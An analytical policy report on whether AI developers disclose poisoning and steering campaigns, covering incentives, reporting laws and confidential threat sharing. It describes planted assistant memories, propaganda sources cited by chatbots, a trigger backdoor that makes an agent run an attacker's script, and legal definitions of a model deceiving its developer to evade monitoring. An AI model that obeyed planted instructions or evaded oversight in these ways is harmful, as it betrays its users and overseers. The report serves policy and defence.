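A warning can help the developer as well as its users. If the buyer in scenario A deletes the planted memory, the assistant gives better advice and the buyer has less to complain about. OpenAI gives a more public-spirited reason for its threat reports. It wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that it shares its findings so that the industry and wider society can better identify and avoid threats.

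Disclosure can also shift blame to an attacker. A developer whose assistant repeats propaganda looks careless, but it may look like a victim if it can show that a foreign state planted the material. The clearest examples so far involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic said it had identified "with high confidence" which labs had copied Claude without permission, based on IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that the largest campaign, by another Chinese company, MiniMax, involved over 13 million exchanges.

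Accusing others of copying a model also makes the model look good. Anthropic came close to advertising when it wrote that the campaigns had targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities". If a developer reported poisoning, people would instead ask why its filters had missed the material. So a developer's willingness to publish about copying is weak evidence that it would publish about poisoning.

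Accusing a foreign competitor can also win political support. OpenAI took its allegations about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, as Just Security reports. In April 2026, the White House's science office issued a memorandum on foreign campaigns to copy American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the memorandum as evidence that the government recognises the threat. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and recommended countermeasures. When OpenAI accused people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI at the end of that month, it could expect sympathy in Washington. It offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

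A report of Russian or Chinese poisoning might win similar support, but a report on ordinary businesses that hide prompts in their links probably would not. If developers publish mainly to win political support, the public will hear more about foreign governments than about businesses, regardless of which does more harm.

A reputation for candour takes longer to bring benefits. Amir and colleagues cite research in which companies gained market value when they volunteered information about their security. For an AI developer, the gain depends on what customers assume about silent competitors. Disclosing an attack makes the developer look better if customers think every developer gets attacked, but worse if they think the silent ones have not been attacked.

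### A payoff example

Suppose that four developers crawl the same web pages and one of them discovers a campaign. The following numbers are illustrative.

| Effect of public disclosure | $ million |
|---|---|
| Legal costs for the developer that discloses | −5 |
| Its lost customers and staff time | −5 |
| Its gains from safer users and a name for candour | +4 |
| Savings for the other three developers, which can clean their own data (3 × 5) | +15 |
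| Gains for users of all four | +6 |

Disclosing leaves the developer $6 million worse off (4 − 10), so it stays silent if it considers only its own interests, even though disclosure would leave everyone together $15 million better off (−10 + 4 + 15 + 6).

A developer that discloses might hope that the others will repay it. Suppose that each of the four developers discovers one campaign a year. If all disclose, each loses $6 million on its own report and gains $15 million from the other three, for a net gain of $9 million. If none discloses, each gains nothing. But a developer that stays silent while the other three report keeps the full $15 million. Whatever the others do, silence is worth $6 million more than disclosure, so all four stay silent and each forgoes $9 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

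Three things could change the result:

- **A rule.** Suppose that the law requires disclosure and regulators catch one silent developer in five. A fine then has to exceed $30 million before its expected cost (0.2 × 30 = 6) outweighs the gain from silence. A rule could also make disclosure cheaper, because a report attracts less attention when every developer has to file them. If that saved the developer $3 million, a fine of just over $15 million would be enough.
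- **A safe harbour.** If the law promised not to use a good-faith report against the developer that made it, the $5 million in legal costs would disappear. The developer would still lose $1 million by disclosing (4 − 5), so a safe harbour alone would not quite be enough.
- **The risk of a leak.** Suppose that a developer caught hiding an attack loses $25 million, because customers and courts treat concealment more harshly. Disclosure then becomes the better choice once the chance of a leak exceeds 24% (6 ÷ 25). With the safe harbour as well, the chance only has to exceed 4% (1 ÷ 25), since the protection doesn't cover developers that stay silent.

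A small risk of exposure can therefore be enough when reporting is cheap. Without legal protection, the same risk would achieve very little.

The example also assumes that disclosure helps other people. If the report taught attackers how to get past everyone's filters, the $21 million in benefits to competitors and users would shrink. If those benefits fell below $6 million, silence would be better for everyone. The case for requiring disclosure therefore depends on what the report contains as well as on the developer's incentives.

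### What happened when companies hid data breaches

Data breaches provide some evidence about how companies respond to the risk of a leak. Amir and colleagues collected 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, an outsider revealed the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. In the other 86, outsiders discovered an attack that the company described as immaterial or declined to discuss.

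After adjusting for movements in the wider market, the team found that share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When an outsider exposed an attack the company had hidden, the average fall was 3.56%.

The gap between 0.72% and 3.56% is better evidence that companies hide serious attacks than that hiding them is a mistake. Among the few companies that published damage figures, hidden attacks cost an average of 1.81% of market value, compared with 0.62% for disclosed ones. Amir and colleagues tried to separate the effect of hiding an attack from the effect of its severity and got mixed results. When they controlled for reported damage in 38 cases, hiding an attack was associated with an extra fall in market value of about 2.3% in the first few days, though the result was only weakly significant. When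 they used differences in state disclosure laws to isolate the effect of hiding, they found no penalty.

To explain this behaviour, the team used a model in which investors can't tell a company with nothing to report from one with something to hide. Investors mark down the shares of every silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack times the average damage from a hidden attack. A company discloses only if the attack would cost it less than this markdown.

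The share prices give a rough estimate of how suspicious investors have to be before a company speaks. The average damage of a hidden attack is taken as 3.56%. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the most that a company will admit to, that maximum is twice the average, or 1.44%. The chance is then:

(2 × 0.72) ÷ 3.56 ≈ 0.40

By this estimate, companies disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened. That threshold could be as low as 20% if the damage is not spread evenly, and it rises to 69% when calculated from the companies' own damage figures instead of share prices.

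If AI developers behave the same way, the public will hear about mild campaigns and miss the serious ones. Poisoning may be even easier to hide than a data breach. Stolen card numbers turn up for sale, and hackers sometimes boast, but someone who plants a backdoor usually wants it to stay unnoticed. Steering campaigns are easier for outsiders to detect, since anyone can ask an assistant questions and check its sources.

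The comparison has limits. Only 8 of the 276 attacks compromised the reliability of a database or website, the category closest to poisoning. Most of the others exposed confidential information. The sample also leaves out hidden attacks that nobody discovered. Share prices don't help explain the incentives of a company that isn't listed.

There is weak evidence that disclosure rules reduce concealment. Amir and colleagues found that companies hid 11.8% of attacks if they were incorporated in states that required them to report certain breaches to the attorney general, compared with 19.0% elsewhere. But the 11.8% is based on just 6 attacks out of 51.

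### Whether disclosure laws reduced harm

A rule that makes companies speak is worthwhile only if someone benefits. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tested this on US laws that require companies to notify people when a breach exposes their personal information. States adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare identity theft in states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. They used reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, and controlled for factors such as income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

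Romanosky and colleagues estimated that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Their estimate had changed as they added data. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported an early result of only 2%, from data that ended in 2007. A later draft put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small. Stricter laws did not work noticeably better than lenient ones.

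One explanation is that many people did not act on the notices. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims ignored them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring. Very few notices specified which of the recipient's data had been compromised.

The laws may not have frightened companies much either. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving over 47 million customer records, but its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later. This fits the Home Depot result. If customers rarely leave after a breach, companies have less reason to fear disclosure, but also less reason to prevent breaches.

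How well a poisoning notice works would depend on whether the recipient can act on it. The buyer in scenario A could delete the planted memory in a minute if the notice explained where to look. A bank in scenario C could do little if it learned only that its model "may have been compromised." If it also knew the dates and the kind of code affected, it could recheck that code.

The identity theft study also has no equivalent of what may be the largest benefit of disclosing poison, that other developers can clean their own data. In the payoff example, the savings from this made up $15 million of the $21 million in benefits to others. The study's 6% reduction is therefore a poor forecast of what disclosure could achieve against poisoning, though it is better evidence of how much ordinary people do when a company warns them.

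### What AI developers have published

OpenAI has published threat reports for more than two years. Its June and August 2026 reports both cover people who misused ChatGPT to influence other people, and neither describes an attempt to change ChatGPT's own answers.

The June report described the case closest to an attack on OpenAI. The company banned two groups of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write social media posts, one blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and the other criticising US tariffs and technology policy. A connected network on X also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which attacked OpenAI's reputation but did not target its model. Most of the posts got little or no response.

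OpenAI disclosed a campaign that had almost no effect, which weakens any argument that a failed poisoning attempt is too minor to mention. The company also had a stake in the subject, since it needs data centres and could present opposition to them as partly the work of a foreign power. It did acknowledge that the campaign exploited existing public concerns about energy prices.

The August report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covers the operation that promoted the International Burke Institute. Besides the copied articles, the institute's website had an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and portrayed Russia favourably. OpenAI estimated the operation's reach among people from social media views and from Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but it did not report whether ChatGPT had ever cited the institute. An assistant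 might retrieve a website full of genuine scholarship under respectable names, and OpenAI is in the best position to check whether ChatGPT did. The omission doesn't mean that ChatGPT cited the site.

By contrast, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports that the operators manipulated their interactions with its models to extract protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working through a task. They wanted to copy what the models could do rather than change what the models told anyone else. OpenAI first saw the attack in early July and published its account on 30 September.

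OpenAI also publishes cases in which its own AI agents misbehave. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The report, more than 30 pages long, includes a list of key technical events and a plan to strengthen security, monitoring and incident response. It could serve as a model for a poisoning report. But OpenAI could reconstruct the incident largely from the behaviour of its own systems, whereas a poisoning investigation would also have to establish what an outsider had done and why.

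The best-known case of a developer explaining an attempt to steer its own model involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions from users on X. xAI soon announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each request. The change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

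xAI's statement covered what had changed, what effect it had and how the company would respond. However, the change was made to instructions that only someone with access to xAI's systems could edit, so this was a different problem from outsiders planting material on the web. xAI also did not publicly name the person responsible. And it had little choice about speaking, because users had already filled X with screenshots of Grok's replies. This is the situation in which the model used by Amir and colleagues predicts disclosure, since the public already knew that something was wrong.

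Microsoft's February 2026 report on memory prompts hidden in links is closer to a disclosure of outside steering. The other disclosures described here reveal almost nothing about how often outsiders try to poison or steer commercial models. Their developers may have found no serious campaigns, may not have looked very hard, or may have kept quiet about what they found.

### Which reports vendors accept from outsiders

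Developers could also learn about poisoning from outside researchers, but many have no public channel for their reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws and found that 36% had no such channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among model providers, 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws or products.

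Vendors that mention data poisoning usually accept reports of it, but few mention it. Piao and colleagues found seven mentions among 264 vendors. Six placed it in scope, equal to about 2% of the vendors, and one excluded it. Other vendors might still accept such a report under a general heading, such as threats to the integrity of their systems.

The study also found that 67% of vendor policies that mention AI offered some legal protection to researchers who report flaws, compared with 18% of those that don't mention AI. This suggests that vendors understand the value of a safe harbour. Similar protection could make their own disclosures less risky.

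Piao and colleagues studied the rules for incoming reports. Those rules don't oblige a vendor to tell anyone else, so a vendor can accept a report, fix the problem and never publish it.

Vendors may also reject useful reports under these rules, because an outsider usually sees a strange answer and not the planted document that caused it. A researcher who noticed an assistant repeating an invented story might report it as a hallucination or as harmful output. Vendors accepted hallucinations in only one of seven mentions and harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22. Some explained that such behaviour is expected of a language model or has no clear effect on security. That is often true, but a vendor that rejects the report for this reason may never check whether someone planted the story.

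## Checking what the law already requires

A developer can choose silence only where no law requires a report. The main laws that might require one are three US state laws on the most powerful AI models, the EU's AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a US rule for publicly traded companies. Most of them apply only after serious harm or a security breach, so a developer that finds planted material often has no legal duty to tell anyone. When a report is required, it usually goes to an agency that doesn't publish it.

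| Rule | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | An anonymised yearly summary, by 2029 |
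| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office | No required publication |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026 | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Authorities, through a single EU platform | A warning to affected users |
| US rule on listed companies | In force as of April 2026, under challenge | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Investors | The whole filing |

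### The three state laws

The state laws require developers to report an incident only if it involves a "frontier" model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer with one model above that threshold and a more popular one below it therefore has no duty to report incidents involving the popular one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

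Developers must report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the Californian law, lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true.
3. Loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury.
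4. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

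The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four-part definition. So does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill that the governor signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the definitions in the other two states.

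The first kind of incident is the closest match for poisoning. Someone who poisons training data changes the weights without accessing them directly, and a victim's lawyer could call this an unauthorised modification. The developer could answer that it ran the training itself and that nobody broke into its systems. But this dispute would matter only if someone had died or been hurt.

Only the fourth kind can apply before any harm occurs. Hu and colleagues built a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. It probably doesn't qualify, because passing tests that lack the trigger is different from actively deceiving the developer. A backdoor that made the model switch off its own monitoring would fit better, but the developer would also have to see a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

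If a poisoned coding agent ran a malicious script inside thousands of companies with nobody supervising it, that could well count as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer would have to report it if the damage came to $1.1 billion, but not if it came to $900 million and nobody was hurt.

Propaganda fits the definition even less, because it involves none of the three kinds of conduct. The laws also exclude risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", such as a false story that an assistant copied from a website.

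The states differ more on timing. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, but that period can start earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for the investigation to finish. In all three states, if a developer finds that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

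All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests. The agencies can share the reports with other parts of government, but the laws create no process for warning other developers. That excludes the largest benefit in the payoff example, the savings when competitors clean their own data.

The penalties are also small. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the payoff example, where regulators caught one silent developer in five, a fine had to exceed $30 million to make public disclosure worthwhile. At those odds, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000. But a confidential report costs the developer much less than a public one, so a smaller fine might be enough to make the developer file one.

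Even when a developer doesn't have to report an attempt, the law limits what it can say publicly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that found a dangerous backdoor could break the law by publishing an assessment that ignored it. The ban would not stop a company from playing down a campaign that only promoted a brand or a political opinion.

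### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Such models are roughly the most capable ones with a large reach in the EU. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left this duty in place.

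The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than the American one. One death is enough to meet it, and the definition doesn't depend on how the model caused the death. If someone suffered serious harm after following medical advice from a poisoned model, the incident would probably qualify even though nobody had hacked anything. But an attempt that leads to none of these outcomes isn't a serious incident.

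The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) Signing is voluntary, but providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the remaining harms. Each period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

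The five-day rule matters most for poisoning because Article 3 doesn't list cybersecurity breaches among the harms. The Code therefore calls for signatories to report some breaches that have hurt nobody. It doesn't define a "serious cybersecurity breach", but its examples, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, both suggest an intrusion. The Code also calls for checking training data for signs of tampering, but lists this under insider threats, alongside background checks on staff. A developer could therefore argue that poison collected from the public web isn't a breach. A regulator could reply that an attacker who installs a backdoor has compromised the model's security, however the data came in.

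The Code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. This may describe scenario C on the day the developer finds the poison. A near miss doesn't require its own incident report. However, signatories must update their Model Report, the document that explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this reasoning. The Code gives near misses as an example of such grounds. The company can take a "reasonable" time to finish the update, and must normally give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a clear duty to tell a regulator about poison that hasn't harmed anyone.

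The public would learn little from this process. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. The Code doesn't require them to publish incident reports.

A developer can file its first report before it knows the root cause. That report covers the dates, the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role and the company's response. Later reports, which can add the root cause, follow at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final one is due within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than a safe harbour, because someone could still use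 the report against the company.

Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools that score loan applicants, will have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty (2025) does not cover the duty for general-purpose models. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. If a bank in scenario C had built a loan-scoring tool on the poisoned model, the tool's provider might eventually have to report an incident that the model's developer never noticed.

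The July amendments also changed who handles such cases. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines. It will also receive those providers' serious-incident reports. This should help when a campaign affects both a model and the assistant built on it, because one regulator would see both.

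### Rules on product security, listed companies and personal data

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products on the EU market. Before it took effect, companies' disclosure of security flaws was mainly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event. According to the trade site TechTarget, these are "actively exploited vulnerabilities", which are security flaws that attackers have used in a real attack, and "severe incidents", which include the compromise of sensitive data and the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product. Article 14 of the Act also counts incidents that are capable of leading to such results, so manufacturers must sometimes report before any harm occurs.

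According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. They must also inform affected users, which none of the AI laws above requires.

It is unclear how far the Act covers AI models. It probably covers an assistant that people install on a phone or computer, along with the remote processing the assistant needs to work. It is less likely to cover an assistant that exists only as a website, because the Act generally leaves standalone online services to other EU laws. Whether it covers a downloadable model is unclear because the model consists mostly of numbers, and the Act regulates products made of hardware or code.

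Even when the law covers the product, it may not cover every kind of poisoning. A backdoor that makes an agent download and run a script fits the words "malicious code" quite well, but training data that makes a model prefer Citroën to Renault does not.

In the US, a rule adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2023 requires listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents publicly under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. "Material" means, roughly, that a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. The company has four business days to report after deciding that an incident is material, as Jenner & Block's *SEC Proposes Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* explained at the proposal stage. Foreign companies listed in the US must file similar reports on another form, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter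 on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

The rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that endangers their confidentiality, integrity or availability. Poison could damage a model's integrity. But the company's own crawler fetched the page, and the company chose to train on it, so it is debatable whether anything unauthorised happened on its systems. Whether the company must disclose could also depend on its size, because the cost of a retraining run that would be material to a small listed company might hardly affect the accounts of Alphabet or Microsoft.

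This is the only rule here that would make the company's own report public, and it may not last. On 10 April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow it (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). According to a LexBlog post, both Republican commissioners opposed the rule when the SEC adopted it, and Republican appointees have since gained a majority.

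The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, may be more relevant to memory poisoning than any of these. It covers breaches of security that lead to the unlawful alteration or disclosure of personal data. A company must report such a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. In Microsoft's hypothetical case, a poisoned memory sends an attacker every update to a user's schedule, which would probably qualify. A note instructing an assistant to trust one supplier would be much harder to describe as a personal data breach.

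### The three scenarios under each definition

The table applies these rules to the three scenarios on the day the developer finds the campaign. It assumes that each rule covers the model or product and that, in scenario C, no one is yet known to have been harmed. Each result depends on the quoted words.

| Rule | A: brands plant memories through links | B: assistants cite a state-linked network | C: poison in a released model |
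|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Not reportable: the claims are "otherwise publicly accessible" | Not reportable, unless the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" |
| AI Act, Article 3 | Not reportable: no "serious harm" | Arguable: "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Not reportable: it has not yet "directly or indirectly" led to harm |
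| Code of Practice | Not reportable: no "serious harm" | Arguable, on the same words as Article 3 | Arguable: "serious cybersecurity breach" |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Arguable: "actively exploited" vulnerability | Not reportable: no security flaw and no "malicious code" | Arguable if the poison can make the product run "malicious code"; otherwise not reportable |
| SEC rule | Not reportable: not "material" | Not reportable: no "unauthorized occurrence" | Arguable: "unauthorized occurrence" and "material" |

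None of the results is a plain "reportable".

The answer in Scenario A depends on whether the link exploits a security flaw. The assistant accepts a request that someone else wrote and stores part of it as if the user had asked. A security team might call that a flaw, and companies have used it. The developer could reply that the user clicked the button and the product worked as designed, or that an ordinary business promoting its brand is not an attacker.

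In scenario B, someone would have to identify an EU law that protects fundamental rights and show that the incident led to a breach of it. That would be difficult after the Latvian election, where the assistants' answers were generally factual even when they cited hostile-state sources. The Code names "harmful manipulation" of large populations as a systemic risk, so signatories must assess and reduce that risk. But the listing doesn't make every propaganda campaign a reportable incident.

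The answer for Scenario C changes if the poisoning causes a death. Suppose a hospital's AI agent runs a planted script, a machine fails and a patient dies. A signatory of the Code would have to report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, or sooner if the event was also a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the state laws, it would still be arguable whether the developer had to report. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, so the developer would have to decide whether the poison was an "unauthorized modification" of the weights or whether the agent's behaviour was a "loss of control", and the laws define neither phrase.

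### Whether the thresholds are too high

A rule that applies only after harm occurs works badly against an attack designed to stay hidden. Victims of a backdoor would see a hacked computer and have no reason to suspect a document planted in training data years earlier. The developer might find the poison long before anyone could connect it to an injury. Meanwhile, other developers could train on the same pages.

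Lawmakers in two of the states considered lower thresholds, then raised them. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original version of New York's law, under which a reportable "safety incident" included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as the model acting on its own in ways the user hadn't requested. That could have covered an agent that runs an attacker's script, even if someone caught it in time. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this definition with California's. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to SB 53 had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

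The argument for high thresholds is that lower ones would flood regulators with trivial reports. Most attempts fail. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would reach the training data, or roughly one in 770. Microsoft found prompts from 31 companies in scenario A alone, so one report per company would mean 31 reports about marketing. Several developers would also report the same campaign, since they crawl the same web. Staff busy with these reports could miss a serious one.

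The strength of this objection depends on which stage triggers the duty. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 developers each detect 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of these enter a training set or search index, and 5% of those that enter measurably change answers.

| Trigger | Reports a year | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | About 27 a day |
| Ingestion | 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 | About 4 a week |
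| Effect | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | Less than 1 a month |

The objection is convincing against a duty to report every attempt, but much weaker against a duty to report only poison that entered a model and could make it run code or disable its safety rules. Few cases would qualify, and each report would be worth reading. The Cyber Resilience Act already filters reports in a similar way, by requiring early reports of flaws that attackers are using but not of routine bugs or of flaws that the manufacturer fixed before anyone exploited them.

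A lower threshold would also give developers more reason not to inspect their training data, since they would have to report more of what they found. The state duties start when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a developer that never inspects its data has nothing to report. A rule on reporting ingested poison would therefore also need to require developers to look for it. The Code's instruction to check training data for tampering is a start, but it doesn't specify how thorough the check must be.

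A government could also find out about poisoning without relying on incident reports. It could require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a backdoor might go undetected in testing. It could instead place its own evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see what the developers find.

Lawmakers could also make developers liable for harm their models cause to other people. That would give developers a stronger reason to prevent poisoning, but also to keep quiet about it unless the law protected those who reported it.

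If the US adopted a federal reporting rule, it could largely replace the state rules. California, New York and Illinois already let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's own if the state recognises it as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report.

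## Telling other developers and the government in confidence

A developer with no legal duty to report a campaign can tell other developers or a government agency in confidence. This avoids many of the consequences that keep companies silent, because customers and journalists never read the report. It could also bring the largest benefit in the payoff example, the $15 million that three competitors save by cleaning their own data. Banks have shared information about attacks this way since 1999. A US law protects companies that do so, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

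### How a sharing centre works

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a body through which organisations in one industry exchange threat information. The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, has thousands of members in more than 70 countries. Suppose that a bank notices criminals emailing its staff a fake invoice that installs malicious software. A warning reaches other banks in four steps:

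1. The bank sends the centre its indicators, such as the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the attached file and the domain that the software contacts. It can do this anonymously.
2. The centre's analysts check the report, compare it with others and strip out anything that would identify the bank or its customers.
3. The centre sends the indicators to its members with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of markings that limit onward sharing. Red means that only the people who receive the warning may see it. Amber lets them pass it to colleagues and clients who need to know, green to the wider security community, and clear to anyone.
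4. The other banks search their email and network logs for the same indicators, block them and tell the centre about any matches.

The matches can show the first bank whether it was the only target or one of many.

A centre for AI developers could work much the same way. In scenario C, the developer that finds poison in a released model would tell the centre which domains carried the planted documents, what phrase the documents share and when its crawler fetched them. The other developers would then search their own training data for the same traces.

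Two of the steps would be harder for AI developers than for banks. Removing the developer's name from a report does little to hide who wrote it when only a handful of companies could have. A bank that finds a match can block a domain within minutes, but a developer that finds one in a released model's training data may have to retrain the model.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government. It removes several of the usual reasons for silence:

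- Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator, provided that it followed the Act's rules.
- Competitors can exchange indicators, and help each other investigate a threat, without breaking antitrust law. This exemption is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*.
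- Nobody can use public-records laws to obtain indicators that a company has shared with federal, state or local government under the Act.
- State and local governments can't use a shared indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activity, though it can inform their cybersecurity rules.

In return, a company must keep the information secure and remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. It must also respect any lawful limits the sender set, so a traffic-light marking can have legal force. A company that reports to the federal government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so a developer that phoned the FBI instead might not be protected.

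The Act protects a developer from being sued for sharing information, but not for whatever went wrong beforehand. If a poisoned coding agent damaged a bank's systems, the bank could still sue the developer over the damage, but not for sending indicators of the poisoning to Google.

Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025 and has since revived it through short-term spending bills. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that it has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years. The latest extension, signed in September 2026, runs until 11 December. On 8 December, the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund the government through 19 March and extend the Act again. Unless Congress passes that bill or another extension in time, the protections will lapse for anything companies share afterwards, though information shared before a lapse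 will stay protected.

Members of both parties support a long-term renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

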